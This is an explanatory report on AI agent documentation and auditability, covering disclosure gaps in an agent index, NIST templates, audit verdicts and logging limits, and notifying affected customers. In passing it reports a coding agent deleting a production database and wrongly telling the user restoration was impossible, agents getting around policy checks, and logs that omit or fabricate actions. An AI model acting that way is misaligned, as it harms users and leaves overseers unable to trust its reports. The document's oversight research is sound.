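The researchers used language models with web search to help find 95 candidates, then chose among them by hand. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely specified tasks. It also needed at least one sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. Twelve of the chosen agents are chat products with tools, five work mainly through a browser and thirteen automate business processes. The results therefore describe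 prominent products and give little information about small developers' agents or those that companies use only internally.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Seven of them divided the work by subject, so that one person could judge a given question for every agent. They relied on documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They then used GPT-5.2 to look for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

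The researchers entered "None found" when they found no public information for a field, and "None" only when they had confirmed that the thing did not exist. A developer that ran a hundred safety tests but published nothing would therefore get "None found", as would a developer that ran no tests. Outsiders can seldom tell the two apart, so the index measures how much developers disclose and can't show how much they test.

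On 12 December 2025, the team sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% replied at all, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. A company may stay silent for many reasons, including the year-end holidays just before the deadline, so a missing reply doesn't confirm that an entry is right. The team also keeps a public form open for later corrections.

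### What developers had and had not published

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, about 17%. Information was missing much more often in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. Business platforms lacked 66% of this information, browser agents 60% and chat products 44%.

Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about third-party testing, but nine had published scores on capability benchmarks. Some other gaps would matter to the people in the email case. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for 21 agents on telling people that they are dealing with an AI. For many business platforms, they couldn't tell from public sources whether a customer can monitor individual runs, so a firm like the insurer might buy an agent without knowing whether it will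 have a usable record after an incident.

Even specialists find it hard to separate an agent's documentation from its model's. Under the index's rules, tests of a model alone normally don't count as tests of the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, yet its entry cites the system card of the model Claude Opus 4.5 for internal and third-party testing. The paper's main findings list four agents with their own system cards, including Claude Code, but one of its case studies counts only two. The totals therefore depend somewhat on what the researchers accepted as a document about the agent.

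The first edition doesn't provide a reliable baseline. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems as of the end of 2024 and found a published safety policy for 13 of them, internal safety evaluations for five (7.5%) and external ones for six. In the second edition, 25 of the 30 agents had no internal results, which leaves at most five, or 17%. The share rose because the second list is shorter, and the number of agents with internal evaluations is no higher than before. The second list also leaves out many of the academic projects in the first and concentrates on large companies' products. Only nine fields stayed the same between the editions, and the first recorded missing information as "None" or "Unknown", without the distinction the second edition makes.

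### Does publication make a developer accountable?

Publishing documentation informs buyers and gives the developer a reason to describe the agent truthfully, or to improve the agent until the description is true. Others can compare the developer's public statements with what the agent does, and if a statement turns out to be false, the developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit.

Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) support parts of this argument in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft. They write that documentation lets outsiders examine a developer's decisions and that inaccurate documents can bring legal and reputational risks. They add that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions, so writing the document could do some good even if few people read it.

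Outsiders can check a statement only if they have evidence of their own. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, publishes the names its crawlers use when visiting websites. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many sites, reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Anthropic states that its crawlers obey robots.txt, the file that lists pages a site wants crawlers to avoid. According to the index, some site operators have reported behaviour that appeared to ignore their preferences, at least until the crawlers picked up new rules. In both cases, other companies' servers had recorded the visits. Nobody outside a developer has a comparable record of its internal safety tests. If the developer publishes its method, outsiders may be able to repeat a test on the product, but they still can't see which other tests it ran.

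This difference also affects how much a developer can expect to lose by making a false statement. If outsiders would discover the falsehood with probability *p*, and the developer would then lose an amount *L*, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The probability *p* may be substantial for a claim about visits to other people's websites, but close to zero for a claim about an unpublished internal test. When *p* is close to zero, even a very large *L* does little to deter a false statement.

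A statement can also become false after publication. If the vendor adds a tool in March and leaves January's description online, a customer who notices the mismatch can't tell whether the vendor lied or forgot to update the page. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend keeping current documents up to date and giving the date of the last update to any information added after release. They also note that a more thorough document is harder to keep current. An old version may be more useful to an investigator than the latest, because the relevant promise is the one in force on the day of the email. Staufer and colleagues archived the web pages they cited, which preserves what those pages contained at the time.

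Other statements are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. HubSpot, which sells business software, reports that the security firm PacketLabs ran penetration tests (simulated attacks) on its Breeze agents. But it publishes neither the method nor the results, so even if the statement is true, a customer can't tell what the testers tried or whether they succeeded. Business platforms also tend to present safety as a matter of compliance and data security, but a certificate that a company protects its customers' data doesn't show that its agent will, for example, attach the right file.

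Model documentation often takes the place of documentation of the agent. Almost all the indexed products rely mainly on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one model card may cover the model used by many different agents. The card could be accurate and up to date but contain nothing about the insurer's email agent, whose prompt, database access and mail tool could each cause a disclosure. Staufer and colleagues note that a platform like HubSpot can't foresee every use of its agents, while the business that uses them can't inspect the model. Neither company alone has enough information to describe the whole agent.

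Finally, a developer can mislead readers without making a false statement. If it runs ten safety tests and publishes the six with good results, every published number can be correct. Staufer and colleagues see a weak form of "safety-washing" when companies publish general safety frameworks but select which evidence to release. Penalties for false statements don't prevent this, and may encourage a cautious company to publish less. An index can slightly reduce the incentive to withhold results by showing one company's "None found" beside a competitor's test results, but only if buyers or regulators act on the comparison. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary.

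Publication gives a developer a reason to be careful about precise claims that others can check, but little reason to make such claims. A published description also can't establish who was responsible for a particular action. Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. They argue that this requires trustworthy records of what happened, which a description can't supply.

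### What NIST's draft standard covers

The NIST draft, numbered AI 300-1 and published in July 2026, might make model documentation more uniform. It contains voluntary templates for describing datasets and models. The basic template for models has eight main fields. In the only compulsory one, the developer must give enough information for a reader to determine whether a particular model is the one described.

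A more detailed default version adds some requirements:

| Information about the model | Status in the default version |
|---|---|
| A short description | Required |
| A version identifier for the document itself | Required |
| Licence terms | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms |
| A version identifier for the model | Recommended if outsiders can use the model |
| Test results | Recommended |
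| Incident reports | Recommended if the model was already in use |
| Evaluation by third parties | Optional |
| A cryptographic signature of the model | Optional |

A developer could therefore follow the standard without publishing any safety results, and two conforming documents might differ greatly in what they reveal. The standard is flexible because some details could expose trade secrets or private data, or help an attacker. But this flexibility also allows selective disclosure, which is one of the main weaknesses in the case for publication.

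The draft doesn't cover whole AI systems, and this is a bigger limitation for agents. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes even a filter that screens the model's output. They explain that documentation of complete systems is less mature and that NIST has found no principled basis for including some components while leaving out others. The draft therefore doesn't cover the insurer's prompt, tools or approval step.

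When the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, commented on an earlier outline, it asked for clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July draft leaves the subject to future work. NIST considered comments received by 16 September 2026 for the next revision, which may be the final one. It plans to then submit the text to the US committee that can propose it as an international standard.

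### Tying a document to a running agent

Even if a vendor documents an agent completely and honestly, the document is of little use to an investigator who can't tell whether it describes the agent that ran. The simplest way to link the document to a run is a version identifier. The vendor labels the document "email agent 2.4", and the harness records the same label for every run. But someone can change the prompt or the tools without changing the label.

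A hash links the description more closely to the configuration. Zhou's certificate hashes the list of tools, and the vendor or insurer could do the same for a file that also contains the prompt and the approval rules, then publish the hash in the document. If the file in use has a different hash, the description doesn't cover that exact configuration. The hash can't show whether the change mattered, because it changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake or removes the approval step.

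A2A also allows companies to sign their agent cards. The signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the contents are true or current. To prevent reuse of an old card, the signed text should include a date or version, and the receiving software has to check it.

Each of these links needs evidence from the run itself. Zhao considers the claim that the deployed agent is the one its developer documented. To support it, the run's records must identify the model, the tool descriptions and each control, such as an approval gate, and all of these must match the versions in force. If the harness writes the identifiers, the investigator has to trust the harness or seek independent evidence of which model ran. Even if everything matches, a document that describes only the model has no information about the approval gate to compare with the records.

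### Documents about deployments and logs

The insurer's own agent needs a document that covers both the vendor's product and the insurer's settings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), circulated as a working draft for comment in September 2026, proposes such a document for banks and other financial firms. Each Profile describes one deployment and identifies the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the responsible owner and when this configuration was in force.

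The Profile states that the agent works reliably within certain limits, which the authors write as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

Here *D* is the deployment, *T* is its level of autonomy, *O* is the setting it operates in, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls that contain it. For the email agent, *O* could be correspondence about open claims, *A*⁺ could include reading one claim and writing to its adjuster, *A*⁻ could include exporting records in bulk, and *C* could include a limit at the mail gateway.

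The autonomy level makes the claim specific enough to test. At level T2, a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect. If the insurer claimed T2, the employee should have seen what the agent was about to send. Under the proposal, the claim would also fail if the approval logs showed that staff accepted requests by reflex.

The complete Profile adds the evidence, the minimum results the agent must achieve, the conditions under which the claim remains valid, and signatures that identify the issuer. The firm cannot issue the Profile if the agent misses a safety minimum, even if the agent performs well on average. The Profile expires after a fixed period or when a material change occurs, whichever comes first. A new model, an extra tool or wider access can void it. This addresses the problem of outdated pages if someone reliably detects such changes.

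Hsu and colleagues also distinguish Profiles by how much support they have. An "Asserted" Profile rests on the firm's own evidence. For a "Validated" Profile, the firm tests the agent in the environment where it runs. For a "Verified" Profile, a qualified independent assessor performs the same tests. Readers could therefore see whether a claim has outside support, which is often unclear in a system card.

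Some firms have too many agents to document each by hand. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues suggest that such a platform should have its own Profile, which sets an upper limit on what any agent there can do. Individual agents would inherit the platform's controls, and the firm could generate their basic Profiles largely automatically. If one agent exceeded the platform's limit, every Profile that relied on that limit would become void. A single failure could thus void thousands of Profiles, but it would also reveal a weakness that all those agents share.

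The Profile is still a description of a configuration at one point in time. An investigator also needs the agent's log, and could save time by knowing in advance what it contains. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for this purpose. It is a short document modelled on the model card, and it answers six questions:

- Which actions does the system record?
- Which phases of a run, such as approvals and retries, does it record?
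- Which policies can an auditor check from the record?
- Can an auditor trace the chain of responsibility?
- What protects the record from changes?
- What can an auditor do if logs are missing?

If the vendor had disclosed on such a card that its harness doesn't save blocked attempts, the insurer would have known before buying that it might never learn how the agent got around a policy check. The insurer could then have asked for a better log or had another program record the attempts. But the card is also the vendor's own statement, and a vendor could fill it in honestly and still be wrong, as SWE-agent's hidden gaps in the Hearsay experiments suggest.

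## What it takes to check one claim

Suppose the insurer's website states that "a person approves every external email". The forty customers want to know whether that was true of the email that carried their records. The statement is documentation, so checking it requires credentials that show an approval and logs that show which emails went out. Zhao uses this sentence as an example of a claim that nobody can check as written. A reader can't tell whether an email without an attachment counts, whether one approval may cover ten emails, or which months the statement covers. If the auditor settles these points after seeing the evidence, the insurer can argue for whichever interpretation suits it.

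### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim must also name who writes each record, and the auditor must be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it gives none of this information.

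The approach comes from accountancy, where the international standard ISAE 3000 requires an auditor to check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before taking on the work. Zhao adds the names of those who wrote the evidence, because an agent often records its own approvals.

Zhao's example is a firm whose agent summarises a folder of documents and emails some of them. The firm's statement about approvals becomes the following claim.

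| Element | What the firm specifies |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
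| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | The gateway's log, if complete for March, shows which emails went out, and the server's log should hold a grant for each |

This claim is narrower than the sentence on the website. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. If the insurer used the same wording and its agent pasted forty records into the body of an email, the claim would not cover that email. A firm can therefore make a claim easier to support by narrowing it, so readers need to see the full wording beside the short version.

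### Three verdicts

The claim is *contradicted* when the records show that an email it covers violated the policy. It is *supported* when the evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

Auditors need to take extra care when the violation is that something is missing. Finding no grant for an email establishes a violation only if the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued one. Otherwise, the grant may have existed but be missing from the log.

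Auditing software had a verdict besides pass and fail long before AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) treats each basic fact as true, false or unknown, because a log may lack events at another site, past events that nobody recorded and anything that depends on subjective judgement. *Operational Identity* (2026), which uses a similar verdict, "undecidable", for audits of identity rules, warns that reporting undecidable results together with passes would make a system that nobody can examine look like one that conforms.

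### What an auditor needs to judge one email

Judging a month of emails depends on judging individual emails. Nian and colleagues divide the evidence for a single action into five dimensions.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Evidence for an email |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The recipient and the attachment |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any earlier attempt, block, retry or approval |
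| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the action complied? | The fields that the policy refers to, such as the grant |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the employee through the agent to the mail tool |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

A log can fail on any one dimension and still do well on the others. It might have every detail of the final email but omit an attempt that a policy check blocked. Nian and colleagues measure lifecycle coverage by both the share of phases recorded and the amount of activity in the missing phases, because a log that covers nine phases out of ten may have missed one step or a thousand. They also admit that a log may not show whether a missing phase never occurred or just wasn't recorded.

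Integrity grades for logs range from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures. A firm can raise an old log's grade by signing it today, but the signature doesn't show whether anyone altered the log before then.

The framework handles rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", but not a rule like "disclose nothing that could identify the customer", which is closer to what the forty customers care about. Nian and colleagues also have not audited any single deployed system on all five dimensions, and the supporting experiments they cite use their own tools.

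### Five states of the evidence

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of evidence. The records are illustrative and no agent was run, so the case explains the method but does not test it.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but it contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the claim about March is true.

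Three systems recorded an email sent on 4 March. At 10:02:11, the authorisation server logged that a signed-in user had approved a grant for this recipient and this attachment. The agent's log entry, three seconds later, refers to the same grant. One second after that, the gateway logged the delivery and computed a matching hash. These three separately written records show that the email complied with P-7. Verifying the claim about the whole month still requires a match for every other delivery.

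On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log records the user's click to confirm in the chat window but lists no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant covering the email. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the March claim even if every other email complied.

For another email, the agent's log contains neither a reference to a grant nor the identifier that would link it to the other records. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. The finding for this email is undecidable, because reporting a violation would treat a lost record as proof that no approval existed. The auditor should report the loss of the log separately.

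Finally, the auditor confirms that the signatures and hash chain in the agent's log are valid. The log lists three outside emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. Perhaps the agent sent the extra email by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log lost the entry, or an employee sent the email from the agent's account. No grant on the server covers this email, so the finding for it is undecidable until another record shows who sent it, such as a gateway record of which program connected. If there had been a matching grant, the auditor would not have needed to know the sender, because an email from the agent would have complied with the claim and an email from a person would have fallen outside it.

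### Confirmation and authorisation

The verdict on the press email depends on the difference between a click and a grant. The agent's interface, which is part of the software under audit, recorded the click, so the entry shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. A grant comes from the authorisation server, which another team runs.

*AI-Auth* (2026), the July version of the AIMS draft on agent identity, makes the same distinction and requires the system to tie each confirmation to a grant from the server. For example, the server can send a notification to the user's phone, so that her answer doesn't pass through the agent. The draft says that approvals in the middle of a task may need further design work. It also leaves each organisation to decide which actions need approval, so the rule that every email with an attachment needs a grant comes from P-7.

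A grant to "send email" would be too broad to settle the claim because it would cover any file and recipient. In *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, Munoz (2026) proposes a signed record that fixes the exact content of the authorised request before the agent sends it. A second record holds the hash of the sent request, so an auditor can compare the two. Munoz works for a vendor, Keel API, and the proposal is an individual draft. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a single-use credential. P-7 has no such limit, so an agent could send the same approved file to the same person twice under one grant.

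Even an exact grant doesn't show what the person who approved it understood. Suppose the insurer's employee never opened the file with forty records, but approved a grant that named the adjuster and the file's hash. The email would comply with P-7, and the statement on the website would be true of it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of that understanding or awareness.

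Some people would require a separate approval for every email. Zhao objects that constant requests may encourage automation bias, and that a grant for a defined batch is just as easy to check. The second point is right, but a batch mainly saves clicks, because the employee would still have to open all ten files to notice that one was wrong.

### Two histories that leave the same log

The extra email at the gateway illustrates a general limit, which Zhao proves in a few steps.

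Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and its log lists both. The claim is true. If the agent also sent a third email, *c*, without a grant, and the harness never recorded it, the claim is false, but the log still lists only *a* and *b*.

An auditor needs a rule that turns records into verdicts. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Suppose the claim is true in one possible history and false in another, but the agent's log is the same in both. A rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

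The same reasoning applies to a log of any length, because the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action that the harness left out. A sound rule that uses only the audited party's records can therefore never return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't change this, because they protect log entries and the harness never made one for *c*.

Approvals have the same problem. If only the harness records that a person approved an email, it could have written the same entry when nobody had approved anything. The auditor needs an independent record of the approval that includes the details the policy requires, such as the recipient.

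If every email must pass through a gateway, the auditor can tell the two histories apart, because the gateway's log contains *c* only in the second. That entry shows that the email was sent. If the grant log is complete and contains no matching grant, nobody authorised the email, and the auditor can return "contradicted".

Supporting a claim is much harder than refuting it. Let *S* be the set of emails the claim covers, and let *G*(*x*) mean that email *x* had a valid grant. The claim is

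*G*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*.

A single *x* in *S* without a grant refutes the claim, even if the auditor knows nothing about the rest of *S*. To support the claim, the auditor has to know that the records include every member of *S* and then check each one.

Suppose the gateway lists 400 emails for March. An auditor who checks 59 of them at random and finds a grant for each can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% lack one, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. But if exactly one of the 400 lacked a grant, this sample would miss it 85% of the time. A sample can therefore support a claim about most of the emails, but a claim about every email requires checking them all. A program can check 400 emails as easily as 59, so it is usually harder to establish that the list is complete. Independent records are necessary for this but not sufficient, because an agent that can send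 a file through a web form can bypass the mail gateway.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, that the audited party can't alter those records, and that if a signed-in account approved a grant, the account's owner approved it.

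Real gateways can fail. If the gateway can lose an entry, a forbidden email could again have left no trace, so "supported" is no longer safe. "Contradicted" may also be wrong if the gateway can attribute an email to the wrong program.

Independence also depends on whom the auditor suspects. In Zhao's case, the firm's IT department exports the gateway's log and its identity team exports the grant log. Both groups are independent of the team that runs the agent, so the firm's management can use their logs to help check on that team. But both groups work for the firm that made the public claim, so someone who suspects the management needs a record from outside the firm, such as the recipient's copy of an email.

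The assumption that the audited party invents no actions matters most when the records contradict a claim. In the press case, the gateway shows that an email left the agent's account, and the agent's log entry shows that the agent sent it. If people share that account, an employee could email the press and add an entry attributing the email to the agent. The auditor would then wrongly report a violation by the agent.

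Dai and colleagues showed that false entries are possible in practice by making a harness add a statement that the model had never produced, but their experiment doesn't show how often this happens without interference. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who reported a change in their organisation described it as positive, but some had seen colleagues falsify records or adjust the timing and content of records. The survey is evidence that people under scrutiny sometimes write false records, though it doesn't establish how common this is among teams that run agents.

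A gateway that reliably identifies the program that sent each email can remove much of this problem, because the auditor no longer needs the agent's entry to establish who sent the press email. Invented entries do less to undermine a verdict of "supported", because an email that exists only in the agent's log has no matching delivery at the gateway.

The assumption about accounts can fail when someone steals a password or uses a colleague's unlocked computer. *AI-Auth* recommends phishing-resistant login methods such as passkeys, which make theft harder but don't stop someone from using an unlocked computer.

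More detailed forms would not remove the need for these assumptions. Brandes distinguishes whether a decision record follows the required format, whether it is specific enough to use, whether it is true and whether the decision was right. Software can check the format, but in Brandes's tests on synthetic records, the format check accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty, and a false record could pass every check.

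Zhao has not tested how well auditors perform with the method. In the proposed test, researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole records and re-sign a shortened log. They could then count how often auditors reached the right verdict and how often auditors reported a violation that had not occurred.

### Six questions and three kinds of evidence

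Some questions about an agent can't be answered by checking a list of actions against a policy. "Is it safe to deploy?" concerns future behaviour, and the usual evidence is a test score. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, the same group's benchmark of methods for spotting agents with more access than their task needs. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of five security rules scored 0.654 overall, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. Scores range from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower them.

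The rules' scores also varied by source, from 0.411 to 0.961, which the overall score of 0.654 doesn't show. On one source, a method that looked only at the order of items in the configuration scored a perfect 1.000, so a high score there reflects how the researchers assembled the data more than how well the method works. A firm could truthfully publish the overall score without showing that the rules would work on its own agents. Zhao therefore recommends that buyers ask for results from each source, a comparison with a trivial method and the exact version tested.

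The table below compares what each kind of evidence shows and who vouches for it. The entries apply when every signature is valid and each document describes the version in use.

| Question | Credentials | Action logs | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it? | The organisation named in the credential, on the issuer's word. A signed web request may identify only the hosting company. | The account or running instance that acted, on the word of whoever writes the log | The product's vendor, on the vendor's word, but seldom the firm that runs it |
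| Which model runs? | The model that the issuer named or tested, on the issuer's word. Attestation can show which weights a machine loaded, on the chip maker's word. | The version recorded for the run, on the harness's or model provider's word | The model that the product should use, on the developer's word |
| Who authorised this act? | The account that approved the grant and the grant's limits, on the authorisation server's word | A click under a user's account, on the harness's word | Whether the product should ask for approval, on the vendor's word, but nothing about this act |
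| Did this act occur? | A grant shows only permission. A signed request shows that someone with the key signed it, on the word of whoever vouches for the key. | The act and its details, on the harness's word, or on a gateway's or recipient's if they recorded it too | Nothing |
| Did no other act occur? | Nothing | Nothing, if the harness is the only writer. A gateway's log can rule out other acts on routes that must pass through it, on the word of whoever runs the gateway. | Which routes the agent should have, on the operator's word, but not which ones it used |
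| Is it safe to deploy? | That a named assessor signed a test result, on the assessor's word | How often recorded runs went wrong, on the word of whoever writes the log, but not what the agent will do next | How a particular version performed in tests, on the tester's word, but not whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

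## Verification by the developer and transparency to those affected

Only the people who receive an audit report learn its verdict. If the insurer commissions an audit and keeps the report to itself, it may know exactly what happened to the forty records without the forty customers knowing that anything happened.

*Verification by the developer* means that the party with the model and the logs uses evidence to establish for itself what its agent did. Where one company builds an agent and another runs it, as in the email case, the operator may do this alone or with the developer's help. *Transparency to those affected* means that someone the agent acted on can learn that it was an AI agent, whose agent it was and what it did. They must get this information in time, and in a form they can use, to protect themselves, contest the action or seek redress. A letter that reaches a customer after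 a thief has emptied her account does not meet this requirement, nor does a copy of a ten-thousand-line log.

Technical work on audits mostly concerns verification. An agent's record could do well on all five of Nian and colleagues' dimensions even if nobody outside the company heard of the incident. The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closer to addressing the customers' concern. It distinguishes auditability, which lets authorised parties reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, which means presenting its decisions in terms that users and affected outsiders can understand. A clear explanation helps customers only if they receive it.

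### Four outcomes of one email

Suppose the adjuster has just told the insurer's employee about the forty records. The insurer might not establish the facts, and it might not tell the customers.

| | The customers hear about it | The customers hear nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The insurer verifies what happened** | It matches the gateway's hash with the adjuster's copy of the file. Within two days, it tells each customer what the file revealed about her and who received it. | It makes the same checks, decides that the adjuster is trustworthy and files the report. |
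| **The insurer verifies nothing** | It asks the agent what it sent and passes on the answer, which is "names and claim numbers only". The file also held bank details. | The employee asks the adjuster to delete the email and mentions it to nobody. |

All four outcomes occur in practice. In 2025, Anthropic used its own records to work out how attackers had used Claude, its AI model, to automate intrusions. It published an account and said it had notified affected organisations. Uber is an example of verification without disclosure, although no AI agent was involved. In 2016, hackers copied the data of 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Uber investigated and paid the hackers $100,000, but kept the breach from the public for about a year.

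In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Nobody had checked the agent's account of the incident before he received it. In the case of SWE-agent's missing tool calls, there was neither verification nor disclosure, because nothing in its saved records showed its developers or users that there were gaps.

An unverified notice can do more harm than no notice. A customer who reads an incorrect notice that the file contained only names and claim numbers has no reason to watch her bank account.

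### The case for relying on the developer

The developer or operator can usually see what the model read and wrote and employs engineers who can interpret those records, while a customer receives at most a letter. The developer or operator can also keep the records confidential, whereas a detailed public account might reveal other customers' data or show attackers which hidden instruction worked. If the developer finds and repairs the fault, everyone who deals with the agent is safer, including people who never hear of the incident. On this view, notifying those affected mostly alarms people who can do nothing with the information.

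Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Visibility into AI Agents* that whoever runs an agent as a service can by default see all its inputs and outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what concerns that tool. But those with access may not keep a record. Some model providers promise business customers not to log their traffic, and the Google version that the paper describes kept logs for only 72 hours, so the provider may have nothing to check if a customer complains a week later.

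Inputs and outputs also don't include everything that follows from them. Only the adjuster knows whether he forwarded the file, and only the customer knows that a stranger telephoned her and quoted her claim number. The developer may therefore often have difficulty discovering the harm, even though it is best placed to reconstruct the run.

Few customers could diagnose a prompt injection, so the point about skill mostly holds. But developers' understanding is limited too. The Singapore Consensus warns that they increasingly use AI to oversee their own internal AI systems, which makes it harder for them to know how well that oversight works. And a customer mainly wants to know whether the file contained her bank details, and she needs no engineering skill to understand the answer.

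Some details are worth keeping secret. Chan and colleagues write that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. They also warn that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. A developer has good reason to withhold the text of a successful attack until it has repaired the weakness. These are reasons to withhold particular details, and perhaps to delay publishing them, but telling a customer that her bank details went to a named firm doesn't help an attacker.

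The argument also assumes that a repair is enough. Correcting the agent protects the insurer's future customers, but it can't retrieve bank details that have already left the firm. The forty people in the file have to take the useful steps themselves, such as watching their accounts or asking for new account numbers. They can't do that until someone tells them, however thorough and honest the insurer's investigation is. Developer verification is enough only when nobody outside has been harmed or can still prevent harm.

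### The case for telling those affected

There are three reasons for disclosure: the developer has a conflict of interest, some harms are visible only to the people who suffer them, and people can't contest an action they don't know about.

The developer has a clear conflict of interest, because it decides what to investigate and report, and an honest report may lose it customers or lead to fines or a lawsuit. In the Uber case, a US jury later convicted the company's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because their false claims fail once others can detect them. A clean public record is therefore weak evidence that a company has nothing to hide. The conflict of interest justifies an outside check, but it doesn't by itself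 show that customers should be told, because an independent auditor could carry out the check without telling them.

The second reason holds for direct harms such as the stranger's telephone call. A customer who knows about the email can connect the two and report the call, which gives the insurer evidence it couldn't have found in its own logs. The reason is weaker for harms spread across many people. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period, where bias may be hard to identify. Suppose it rejects 60% of men and 70% of equally qualified women. Each rejected woman knows only about her own refusal, which could also have happened under a fair system. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance would typically produce a gap of about two percentage points, so a gap of ten would stand out. Detecting the bias therefore requires figures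 for the whole group, which applicants don't get from being told about their own cases.

The right to contest is the best reason for disclosure, because even perfect verification can miss an error that the affected person would notice. Suppose the insurer's agent rejects a claim because the file wrongly dates the accident to the day before the policy began. An auditor finds that the agent read the file correctly, applied the right rule and recorded every step. The customer is the person most likely to know that the date is wrong, but she can get the decision corrected only if she learns which date the agent relied on.

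Together, these reasons support telling the people directly affected by an action what the agent did and on what basis, but not giving everyone the whole log.

### Other people's data and unreadable logs

Sending the forty customers the raw log to explain the insurer's mistake would make it worse. The relevant entry contains the whole attachment, so each customer would receive the other 39 customers' records. This would add 1,560 disclosures between customers to the single disclosure to an adjuster.

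Few of the customers could understand the log anyway. O'Neill compares such disclosure to medical consent forms, which patients sign without understanding them. The forms protect doctors from liability, but she thinks a simpler and honest account might earn more trust. In her view, systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders usable evidence. A system that only gives institutions a reason to behave well may undermine trust. She notes that polls generally showed trust declining in the decades when accountability became stricter. This is a correlation, and O'Neill accepts that real malpractice explains some of the decline.

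Publishing more can make deception easier. In her fourth Reith Lecture, *Trust and Transparency*, O'Neill argues that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deliberate misinformation. A company could hide an embarrassing entry among thousands of others and truthfully claim to have disclosed everything.

Shortening the account can also make it misleading or uninformative. O'Neill gives the example of school league tables, which parents can easily understand but which treat an exam pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other. A letter stating that "limited data about some customers" left the firm would be just as easy to read, but nearly useless. She also rejects a division of labour between "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

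A notice can be short and still be tied to evidence. For the email, it could state that an AI agent acting for the insurer sent the file, when and to whom it was sent, and which of the customer's details it contained. It could also explain how the insurer knows this, what the insurer couldn't establish and what the customer can do next. If she doubts the notice, an expert should be able to examine the evidence on her behalf. This takes more work than publishing a log or a press release, but it answers both objections.

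### Auditors, embedded evaluators and partial disclosure

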